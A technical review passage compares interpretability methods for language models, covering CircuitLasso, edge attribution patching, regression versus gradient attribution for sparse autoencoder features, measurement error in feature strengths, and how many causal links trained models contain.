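*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known algorithm in chosen components. The training swaps a component's activation between two inputs and adjusts the weights until the output changes as the algorithm requires. It also adjusts them so that the other components have no effect. Yin and colleagues used 16 of these networks, with two to eight true links each, and a seventeenth that completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John.

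The competing methods were edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refinement called EAP-ig. EAP approximates path patching with slopes. It scores the link from A to C by multiplying the change in A between two prompts by the slope of the model's output with respect to C's input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains that a single forward and backward pass gives approximate scores for every link. EAP-ig averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, because the slope at one point can be inaccurate when the network's output curves strongly.

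The table shows total links across the 16 synthetic networks, which together contain 53 true links. The structural Hamming distance and running time are averages over all 17 networks.

| Method | True links found | False links | Mean distance | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 23 | 7 | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-ig | 27 | 9 | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 17 | 14 | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

Missed links made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, and nearly all of its false links came from two of the 16 networks. It matched EAP-ig's average distance on most of the synthetic networks but did not beat it on any. It found no true links in four networks, compared with one for EAP-ig.

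The distances make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the circuits are so small. A method that returned no links would have an average distance of 3.31 on the 16 synthetic networks, compared with 2.35 for CircuitLasso, 2.19 for EAP-ig and 3.08 for EAP. EAP also has the worst overall average. But if the overall averages weight all the tasks equally, they imply that EAP did best on the Mary-and-John task, the only one that involves ordinary language, with 12 errors compared with about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig.

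A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average distance to 2.84, but it took 3.7 times as long as the linear version and, on average, longer than EAP-ig. The use of linear formulas is evidently not the main source of the errors.

The choice of prompts probably helped CircuitLasso. EAP needs pairs of prompts that differ in something the circuit responds to, and Yin and colleagues gave CircuitLasso both halves of each pair as data. This isn't an intervention inside the network, but it makes the relevant components vary, which ordinary text may not. *InterpBench* describes its networks as very small and limited to one algorithm each, and treats them as a minimum test that a method must pass if it is to work on large models. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work, especially on features, because the connections in these tests are between attention heads and MLP layers, not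 features.

### Features in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the 8,551 sentences mentioned earlier, which linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. They regressed the label on the last layer's features, picked features with large coefficients, and traced each one back through its strongest predictors in the layer before.

Some of the resulting paths make sense. A feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12 leads back to similar features in layers 11, 10, 9 and 8, and the one in layer 11 is specific to "himself". Other links are dubious, such as the one mentioned earlier from hunger and thirst to "-self".

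Averaging activations over the tokens of a sentence can suggest a causal link that is impossible in the model. One of the paper's example sentences is "He said that himself was hungry", where the "-self" feature is active only on "himself". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect what it computes at "himself". Averaging discards the word order that would have ruled out a link from a feature at "hungry" to the "-self" feature, and keeps only the fact that both are active in the same sentence.

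Yin and colleagues also flag a link from a feature for eating to one for hunger, because people are hungry before they eat. This link isn't necessarily an error, since a model needn't compute features in the order that events happen in life.

The link from the last layer to the label is weak. With the chosen penalty, the regression classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of new ones. With a penalty strong enough to remove almost every coefficient, it still scored 69.1%, the same as answering "grammatical" every time. The label also comes from linguists, not GPT-2, so this last step isn't a link inside the model.

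Yin and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation. Switching off the selected features in GPT-2 gave similar results to switching off features chosen by the gradient-based method of Marks and colleagues. This supports the choice of features but not the links between them. To test the links, they set individual coefficients to zero in their own linear formula, which shows how much the formula depends on a link but not whether GPT-2 depends on it.

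### Removing a gender bias

In their last test, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from a biography, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They ranked one layer's features by their lasso coefficients, searched the top ones by hand for features related to gender, set those to zero and retrained the classifier. The table shows its accuracy on balanced data.

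| Model | No correction | CircuitLasso | Marks and colleagues | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 94.2% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 95.7% |

On Gemma-2-9B, this took 125 seconds of computing instead of 1,056, and left 59 features to look through instead of 71.

Regression is well suited to this task because the classifier is a linear function of the features, so a feature's coefficient is by construction its effect on the classifier. The test requires no changes inside the language model and involves no links between features. Yin and colleagues present it as a demonstration of usefulness, not as a test of circuit discovery.

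### Copies in neighbouring layers

The "-self" path also shows a difficulty that the residual stream creates. Layers only add to the stream, so each layer mostly contains what the previous one did. *Deja Vu* (2023) found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction) between the activations of successive layers in OPT-175B, a large language model. It attributed this to the residual connection, since the stream is much larger than what any one layer adds. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found that one layer's activations are almost a linear function of the previous layer's, with a score of 0.99. The score fell when they removed the part that the residual connection copies.

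Suppose a feature in layer 8 has a near-copy in layer 9, with a correlation of 0.98, and a component in layer 10 depends only on the copy. The layer-8 feature alone predicts 96% of the variance in that component, so using the copy instead improves a regression's fit very little. If the regression includes both features, estimating their coefficients to a given precision takes about 25 times as many measurements as it would if they were uncorrelated.

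On perfect data, the lasso would still choose the copy over the layer-8 original, but only narrowly. If the layer-10 component also depends on another feature that is uncorrelated with the copy, a correlation of 0.05 between that feature and the original is enough to violate the irrepresentable condition. Measurement error in the copy with a variance of just 0.05 would make least squares give the original a larger coefficient (0.55) than the copy (0.44). Overwriting the copy would show whether the layer-10 component depends on it.

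If the predictors come only from the layer just before, as Yin and colleagues do for features, the original and its copy won't both be predictors in the same regression. The strongest links will then often be between an original and its copy, which are real but uninformative.

Some features are copied from layer to layer, but many don't last, even though the residual stream as a whole changes slowly. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. A feature for panic persisted through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbouring layers. But at a correlation cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared from one layer to the next, and in later layers about 80% did. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis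 with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on all layers at once and expected features to switch on and stay on, but for any one token, many were active in only one layer.

Some links only show a feature being copied from one layer to another, and researchers can find these copies without recorded activations. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches features across layers by comparing the autoencoders' weights. Removing such matches from a regression's output would leave the links where a layer may have computed something new.

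Balcells and colleagues also ablated features and found that the correlation between two features was only weakly related to the effect of one on the other. In one pair of layers, 86% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer of the 10 million tokens. The sentences that Yin and colleagues used contain fewer than 100,000 tokens in total if they average about ten tokens each. Averaging over a sentence increases how often features are active together, but for many pairs the regression must still depend on a handful of sentences.

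### Why recordings don't fix the effect of an intervention

Researchers usually find features by how their activations vary with the model's behaviour, and then use them by intervening, for example by switching a feature off. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask more generally whether the activation evidence determines the result of the intervention.

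Their proof that in general it doesn't extends the earlier example in which B is always twice A. In every recording, B − 2A is zero. Any multiple t of it can therefore go into the formula for C without changing a single recording:

C = 3B + t × (B − 2A)

But raising B by 1 while A stays fixed now changes C by 3 + t, which can be any number. The same argument works whenever an intervention moves activations, on average, in a direction that doesn't occur in the recordings. Correlations, significance tests and regression coefficients are calculated from the recordings, so they stay the same whatever t is.

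In the tests by Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside the recorded directions. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length. Each group had at most 11 prompts, which can differ from each other in at most ten directions. More varied text reduces the problem. A token's activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and a few thousand different texts could easily vary in all 768 directions. If they do, the proof no longer applies to interventions at that token. It still applies to a regression that treats 32,768 features as separate variables and is fitted to only 8,551 sentences.

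The proof also covers every kind of network, including those in which everything affects everything. Someone who uses a lasso assumes that links are few. In the example, this assumption narrows an infinite family to the two candidates that need only one link, C = 3B and C = 6A, but doesn't determine which is correct. The l1 penalty would favour C = 3B whichever wiring was true, because 3 is less than 6, and scaling the columns to equal size would produce a tie.

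### Three sources of the gap

Anyone who has the model can compute the missing information. Guo and colleagues multiply the change that an intervention makes to the activations by the gradient of the model's output, then average over prompts. This average, which they call the attribution, predicts the effect of a small intervention. They compare it with the prediction from a regression of the output on the feature. The difference between the two splits exactly into three parts, which they illustrate with tiny examples. The last column of the table gives the effect of the full intervention.

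| Source of the gap | Example | Intervention | Regression | Gradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | x is −1 or 1, output is x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two identical features, only the second affects the output | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the change varies with the slope | x is 0 or 2, output is x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

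The curvature part arises because a regression fits a straight line between the recorded points, while the gradient is the slope at those points. Correlated features cause the omitted-variable part, and adding the right predictors to the regression can remove it. The curvature part remains, and it matters for ablation, which changes a feature a lot on prompts where it is strong and not at all where it is inactive. In that example the regression happens to be right, and the gradient is off by a factor of two because it describes only the start of the path from 2 down to 0.

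### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an autoencoder at one layer of each model and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals or adding numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer. Their regression, which they call a probe, is much simpler than a lasso because its only predictor is the activation at the last token along one feature's direction.

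The first test was to steer the models by adding a small amount of one feature at the last token. For the features with the largest regression coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect, and in 21% to 50% of cases it had the opposite sign to the gradient prediction. The gradient prediction was almost exactly right in all 380 cases, but this is nearly guaranteed for a small enough step. When the step was five times the feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient prediction was off by more than half in 39% to 74% of cases.

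Switching off single features is a harder test for the gradient. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign and how strongly it correlated with the actual effects within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
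| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The regression's sign accuracy of 17% to 35% is much worse than a coin toss because the probe reads only the last token, and many features are active only on earlier ones. For these features the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. The 17% to 35% therefore mostly reflects how often the probe predicts any change, rather than how often it predicts the wrong direction.

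Guo and colleagues also refitted the probe on activations averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, which is closer to what Yin and colleagues do. This nearly eliminated the blind spots, but the predictions were still too large, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and had the opposite sign to the gradient in 16% to 54% of cases.

With so few prompts in each group, chance accounts for some of the gap between regression and gradient. For the features with the largest coefficients, individual tests confirmed a gap in only 177 of 380 cases. But Guo and colleagues also simulated the case where regression and gradient agree, and in 20,000 runs per model, the typical gap was never as large as the one they observed.

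### How far the two papers disagree

CircuitLasso and the paper by Guo and colleagues measure different things, so the second doesn't refute the first. Yin and colleagues ask whether a link exists, and they can compare their answer with the true wiring only in tiny networks. Guo and colleagues ask how much an intervention on one feature changes a real model's answer, and they can check by intervening, but they never test a link between two features. CircuitLasso adjusts for thousands of other features, which should reduce the omitted-variable part of the gap but can't remove the curvature part. When Guo and colleagues chose features by coefficient, the curvature part was at least as large as the omitted-variable part in the typical steering test on three of the four models.

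Adjusting for other features seems to help. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features in several ways and switched each set off on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or by single-feature coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects in only 23 of the 28 when compared with sets chosen by FDFI, a method that starts from a regression on all the active features together. The average difference between the gradient and FDFI sets was not clearly distinguishable from chance, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average.

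The conflict is sharper when Yin and colleagues use the coefficients to trace circuits. They say the coefficients aren't exact effects, but they follow the largest ones from layer to layer. In the steering tests, the feature with the largest single-feature coefficient was the most influential in 2 of 28 cases, and a random choice would be right in about 3. The gradient identified the most influential feature in all 28 cases when the steps were small, and in 16 when each step was as large as the feature's highest activation. Lasso coefficients may rank features better than single-feature coefficients do, but nobody has tested this by intervening on features in a large model.

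### What regression still saves

CircuitLasso runs one fewer forward pass and one fewer backward pass per prompt than EAP, but it also has to run a regression. Longer prompts increase the compute needed for the passes but not for the regression, so CircuitLasso takes less compute than EAP when prompts are long enough. By the formulas of Yin and colleagues, that length is about 32 tokens for a model the size of GPT-2 small with 24 recorded locations, if the regression takes 100 steps to converge. The formulas leave out constant factors, so this figure is rough.

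With features, however, the regression can take more computation than gradients. One step of the regression over all 11 pairs of neighbouring layers takes about 100 trillion multiplications for 8,551 sentences, unless the software exploits the many zeros. The forward and backward passes for the same sentences take roughly 30 trillion, and expressing the gradients in terms of features takes about as many again. So gradients are more reliable and need less computation for finding which features affect the model's answer.

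Regression keeps its advantage over backward passes for a complete map of links between features. A backward pass gives the effect of every earlier feature on one outcome, so each later feature needs its own pass for each sentence. For 32,768 features and 8,551 sentences, that is 280 million passes through a layer. Skipping the features that are inactive on a sentence reduces this to 2.6 million if each sentence activates 300 features. Regression needs no backward passes, and it also works on stored activations when the model is no longer available.

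Researchers can also use regression to find candidate links, then prune the false ones with gradients or path patching. Checking a thousand candidates on one text takes only a thousand tests. But pruning can't recover links that the regression missed, and CircuitLasso missed 30 of 53 on the synthetic networks.

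## Where does measurement error come from when every activation can be read exactly?

Activations have no sensor noise, so a regression on neurons or attention head outputs has exact predictors. Measurement error arises when an autoencoder converts the activations into features, because the feature strengths are only estimates.

The translation is a sparse regression, which the autoencoder repeats for every token. The activation is the outcome, the dictionary's directions are the columns of the design matrix, the strengths are the coefficients, and ε is the remaining error. For GPT-2 small, this can mean 768 equations with 32,768 unknowns. Correlation and shrinkage can therefore cause the same problems here as in a lasso, before anyone has regressed one feature on another.

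Whether a feature's recorded strength can be wrong depends on what "feature" means. If a feature is whatever the encoder computes, its recorded strength is correct by definition, and the leftover ε acts as a set of omitted variables. If features are instead the model's own variables, which the dictionary is supposed to find, the recorded strengths can contain measurement error. A claim that one feature drives another inside the model usually relies on the second meaning. Nobody knows the true variables of a language model, so researchers can measure these errors directly only on artificial data.

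### A good reconstruction can hide wrong strengths

In a real model, ε is the only error anyone can compute exactly, but it does not show how wrong the strengths are. In the earlier example with two measurements and three unknowns, coefficients of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0.25, 1.25) gave identical measurements. If the first list were true and an autoencoder returned the second, it would have no reconstruction error, but all three strengths would be wrong.

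The usual reconstruction score can also make ε look smaller than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction, because a few activations are enormous. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high score however badly it reconstructs the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

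### The encoder takes a shortcut

An exact method would solve a separate lasso for each token. A standard encoder instead scores each feature with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, and sets low scores to zero. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, this is fast but may not return the best sparse answer. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap.

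O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder always has a gap if two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, even when compressed sensing could recover the strengths. The gap arises because the scores are linear in the activation, so they can vary in no more directions than the activation has dimensions, however many features there are.

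For example, three features might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The third direction is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, so a weighted sum that is positive for the third must also be positive for the first or the second. An encoder that detects feature 3 will therefore also detect it when only feature 1 or only feature 2 is active, if that feature is strong enough. Raising the cutoff makes these false detections rarer but causes the encoder to miss feature 3 when it is weak. Basis pursuit avoids this problem, attributing (1, 0) to feature 1 alone and (0.8, 0.6) to feature 3 alone.

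O'Neill and colleagues inferred strengths much more accurately in their tests when they used more elaborate encoders, which needed little extra computation. Researchers can also keep a trained dictionary but solve an optimisation problem for each token instead of using the encoder. This removes the encoder's error but brings back the lasso's own error.

When only one feature is active, the irrepresentable condition holds unless another feature has the same direction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the condition necessarily fails when a dictionary has more features than dimensions. If the 32,768 directions in a GPT-2 small dictionary were random, the worst false feature would typically have a total of about 0.6 with 16 active features, which satisfies the condition, and about 1.3 with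 64, which doesn't. Real directions are probably more alike than random ones, which would make failure more common.

### Strengths that shrink or vanish

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out the best solution for a simplified autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no l1 penalty. In one example, three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

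The error here has two sources. First, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. The activation is therefore the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and neither a measurement method nor a later layer could tell the difference, so this part of the error needn't mislead anyone about links. Second, the encoder causes the rest of the error, from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0), and a later layer can respond to what the encoder has lost.

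Errors of this sort can create false links. Suppose two features have directions 120 degrees apart, and each is independently active in 30% of recordings, always with strength 1. When both are active, the encoder records 0.5 for each. If a later component equals the first feature, least squares on the recorded strengths gives a coefficient of 1.09 for the first feature and 0.09 for the second, whose true coefficient is 0. The true link looks slightly too strong, whereas classical error would have weakened it. If each feature is active in only 10% of recordings, the coefficients fall to 1.03 and 0.03. This fits Cui and colleagues' result that the autoencoder recovers the true features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together.

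An l1 penalty can also remove a process spread over many directions while keeping a simpler signal that accompanies it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for a dictionary that contains all the right directions. Suppose the penalty lowers every strength by 0.2 and removes those below 0.2. A cue with a strength of 1 in one direction drops to 0.8 and retains 64% of its squared size. A process of the same overall size, spread over 100 directions, has a typical strength of 0.1 in each and retains about 1% of its squared size.

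Ma and colleagues tested features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which other researchers' methods would select as "reasoning" features. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features became active after the researchers inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. A regression that finds a link from such a feature may therefore have found a link from a word like "wait" rather than from reasoning.

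Some autoencoder features are never active, which makes them omitted variables in the regression. In simulations by Chaudhry and colleagues with 1,024 very similar directions, this was true of more than 95% of the features in one common type of autoencoder.

### Directions that mix several features

The directions in the dictionary can be wrong too. Whoever trains an autoencoder must choose how many features should be active on a typical token, and most studies have treated this as a free choice. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial activations with known features to test the effect of this choice.

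Their smallest test had five features at right angles, with two active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the others. An autoencoder with an average of 2 active features learned all five directions. With an average of 1.8, training moved the other four directions towards feature 0, even though training started from the correct directions. When feature 0 tended to be absent while the others were active, the four directions gained a negative component along feature 0 instead.

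In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only 5. It learned mixed directions and had a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher comparing reconstruction errors would choose the wrong dictionary. A limit of 18, which was too high, also produced mixed directions, but many directions were still correct.

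Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 200 features should be active per token in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Many public dictionaries have fewer than 100 active per token. They base the estimate partly on how similar the dictionary's directions are to each other, a measure they consider better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

Mixing can produce a false link without losing any information. Suppose features 0 and 1 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. Feature 0 is recorded exactly, but the recorded strength of feature 1 is its true strength plus 0.3 times that of feature 0. If a later component equals the true feature 1, least squares gives a coefficient of 1 for feature 1 and a false link of −0.3 from feature 0. The false link cancels the mixing, so the fit is perfect and there is no sign of a problem in the data. A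 lasso also includes the false link when its penalty λ is below about 0.15.

### Disagreement between training runs

If autoencoders recovered a model's true features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Delisle and Tan trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starting points and counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. The averages for the five worst-affected models ranged from 43.5 to 48, whereas only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly drawn features would be unmatched.

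Measurement error comes from the dominant direction in the activations. A single feature can reproduce this direction, but so can many features that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel out. Each run finds a different set of these features. Removing one feature from the set upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so these features rank at the top. In a regression, they would be columns that can be interpreted only together.

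The problem was smaller in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. There, second runs contained 87% and 92% of the top 50 features. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the strengths, as a lasso does, reached at least 95% in all eight models tested. For the other autoencoders, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, which raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Even then, only 44–68% of all features in a dictionary had a match.

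Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more agreement in two models that turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes they trained, up to 131,072 features. They also proved that dictionaries recover more of the true features as they grow, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that true sparse features exist, that the dictionary uses the right number of active features and reconstructs its input almost as well as possible, and that the features' directions and co-occurrence meet certain conditions.

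Agreement between training runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because two runs can make the same mistake. When too few features are active, mixing features together lowers the training error, so training favours mixing in every run.

### Features just below the cutoff

Many autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. One public dictionary for the small model Pythia-70M keeps 16 of 32,768. The seventeenth feature is set to zero even if its score is almost the same as that of the sixteenth. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines how this cutoff affects links between features in neighbouring layers.

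Li set one feature to zero and recorded the change in the next layer's features. In five public pairs of dictionaries, this changed which features passed the cutoff in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left accounted for most of the total change, because their strengths jumped between zero and roughly the cutoff. An attribution graph, which predicts such changes from gradients, normally assumes that the same features stay selected. Its median error on the main Pythia-70M pair was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting the features again from their predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

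The jumps are partly an artefact of the autoencoder. When Li put the more accurate strengths back into the model, they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs less well, with an error of 0.285 compared with 0.146. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. The features that enter and leave imply a larger change than the model makes, and a simultaneous change in ε cancels the excess. ε therefore changes with the recorded strengths, so it isn't independent noise.

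The cutoff also explains much of the difference in links between runs. Li rewrote each feature of one run as a combination of features from a second run. This reproduced 85% of the links, measured by their squared size, but only 47% when the combinations were limited to the second run's selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that loss.

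### When recovery works

Compressed sensing suggests that sparse features should be recoverable from fewer dimensions, and Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that this can be true inside trained classifiers. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- At most k of the underlying variables are active at once.
- The labels depend on a linear compression of these variables that never maps a list with between 1 and 2k non-zero entries to zero.
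- The network has at least as many dimensions as the compressed signal.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss.

The part of the network's activations that affects the classification then uniquely determines the variables, but finding them with an l1 penalty again requires a somewhat stronger condition.

In a test with 16 variables in 8 dimensions, a lasso that was given the compression recovered the variables almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. Least squares recovered about half of their variance. When the method also had to learn the dictionary, the average correlation between true and recovered variables was about 0.86 with one active variable, and lower with more.

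The last result is the relevant one for studying language models, because their dictionary has to be learned. It is compatible with the failures above because Zhou and Klindt show that the activations can contain enough information to recover the variables, while O'Neill and colleagues and Cui and colleagues show that a one-step encoder may not extract that information. Zhou and Klindt also regard the assumption that a true set of sparse variables exists as the largest gap between their theory and real data.

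### Why the standard corrections don't fit

The errors in feature strengths break every assumption of the classical model:

| Classical assumption | What happens with features |
|---|---|
| Errors average zero | An l1 penalty lowers all active strengths, and a cutoff removes weak ones |
| Errors don't depend on the true value | A feature just below the cutoff loses its whole strength, while one just above it keeps its strength |
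| Errors in different features are unrelated | Features compete for a limited number of places, and mixed directions add one feature's strength to another's |
| Errors in predictors and outcome are unrelated | The residual stream carries whatever one autoencoder missed to the next layer, where a second autoencoder may miss it too |

The last entry is an inference from the architecture. If it is right, shared errors could create apparent links between unrelated features, as they do when the predictor and outcome come from the same noisy recording.

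Applying a standard correction can make the estimates worse. In the mixing example, the error in feature 1 is 0.3 times feature 0, so its variance is 0.09. Subtracting this variance changes the false link from −0.30 to −0.37 and the true link from 1 to 1.11. A valid correction would also need the covariance between the errors and the true strengths, which is assumed to be zero in the classical model. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague also assume Gaussian errors and leave open how well the corrections work for bounded or discrete predictors, but feature strengths are never negative and are usually zero.

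No published study appears to have measured the covariance of these errors in a language model, or to have tested an error-in-variables correction on features. The closest work comes from social science. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes a correction for predictors that a machine-learning model has constructed, such as the emotional content of a speech. The correction allows the error variance to differ between observations but requires the errors to be independent across observations.

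Retraining a dictionary could provide the repeated measurements that corrections need, but it would not correct errors that both runs share. Two runs would give two estimates of each matched feature, and one could serve as an instrument for the other. This is an inference from the statistics, and no one has tested it on features. Jerzak and Jessee, who use two measures of one predictor in this way, assume classical errors. If both runs mix feature 0 into feature 1 by the same amount, their estimates agree perfectly, the estimated error variance is zero, and the false link stays at −0.3.

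Runs with different training data or different numbers of active features would probably share fewer errors, but they would also have fewer features in common. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Artificial activations like those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would be a better place to start, because the researcher knows every true strength and so could compute the full error covariance and check whether any correction removes the false links.

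## Are the links inside trained models few enough for the method?

The lasso needs few measurements only if each outcome has few causes. Regressions on trained models differ widely in how well they meet this condition. A model's score on a skill can depend mainly on a handful of attention heads, but a single feature or neuron in an ordinary model may have a hundred or more direct causes, most of them weak. Developers can train models with far fewer links, but these can need much more compute to run.

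### What the lasso returns when most links are weak

Suppose an outcome has five strong causes with coefficients of 1 and 500 weak ones with coefficients of 0.1, among 4,000 independent candidates with variance 1. The weak causes together account for half of the variance. Wainwright's threshold for finding all 505 is about 8,700 measurements, more than twice the number of candidates.

With 1,000 measurements, the lasso can still find the strong causes. The weak ones act as noise with a standard deviation of 2.2, and λ has to be about 0.3 to keep out chance correlations. The lasso selects the five strong causes, with coefficients of about 0.7 each, and one or two of the 500 weak ones. Which weak ones it selects varies from sample to sample. The rest of the weak causes' effect ends up in the error term.

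Correlated predictors make the result worse. For example, a feature for the topic of a text might have a correlation of 0.04 with each weak cause but no effect on the outcome. If this feature, F, has variance 1, its covariance with the outcome is 500 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 2, twice that of a strong cause, so the lasso selects F first. F can account for 80% of the variance that the weak causes produce, and even with unlimited data none of them enters the model until λ falls to about 0.02. At λ = 0.3 the result looks like a simple circuit with six links, but the link from F is false and is the strongest of the six.

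### 1.4 million links from one layer

The most complete count so far comes from Geneformer, the model of gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov) reports 1,393,850 links from 4,065 features in layer 5 to features in three later layers. The layer 5 features had an average of 343 outgoing links each, with a median of 284 and a maximum of 2,138, and only eight had none.

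A regression explains one later feature at a time, so the number of incoming links matters more:

| Later layer | Links from layer 5 | Share of possible pairs | Incoming links per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 694,646 | 3.7% | 151 |
| 11 | 443,381 | 2.4% | 96 |
| 17 | 255,823 | 1.4% | 56 |

Only the links to layer 6 are direct. An ablation in layer 5 can reach layer 17 through features in any of the eleven layers between them, and Kendiukhov measured the total effect. Half of the 1.4 million links may therefore be indirect.

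Only 151 of the 4,065 candidates (3.7%) are causes, but the Wainwright threshold is still about 2,650 measurements. Random ablations would therefore save at most a third of the runs that Kendiukhov needed to ablate each feature separately, and they would save none for a later feature with more than about 230 causes.

The number of links depends heavily on what qualifies as one. Kendiukhov required a Cohen's d above 0.5 and a consistency score above 0.7 across 20 cells. Cohen's d divides an average change by the spread of the values, so a tiny change can qualify if it is regular enough, whether or not it affects the model's output. Geneformer's autoencoders keep only 32 features per token. Li found in Pythia-70M that a small change can push features across such a cutoff and make their recorded strengths jump, which may have added links to Kendiukhov's count.

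With only 20 cells, some links could also be due to chance, but it probably isn't the main source. An earlier trace of 30 features used 200 cells, which should make chance links much rarer, yet it found about 145 links per feature in each later layer, compared with 114 here. Those 30 features were among the best understood biologically, so they may not be typical. Kendiukhov also notes that 20 cells are too few to detect small effects, which would make the count too low.

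The effects weren't additive either. Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three related features, and the combined effect was typically just under 60% of the sum of the separate effects. For pairs, it was about 74%. Each set contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some of the shortfall may arise because an earlier feature acts through a later one.

### Few components can have many links

A skill can depend on few components even when those components have many links to each other. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. When they held all other neurons at their average values, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

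The link count started with the 1,000 most important neurons, which allow up to 500,000 links on each example. Keeping 80% of the model's preference required about 100,000 links, or roughly 100 incoming links per neuron.

Circuits built from the activations of individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the layer's nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to become meaningful during training. With a better method for scoring components, neurons also did about as well as autoencoder features.

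Autoencoders limit how many features are active on each input, but not how many links each feature has. Turner, Wu and Batson measured the number of links in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which is small enough to examine completely. They replaced its MLP layer with sparse features and multiplied out the weights to get the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it can reach. This gave 331 million weights.

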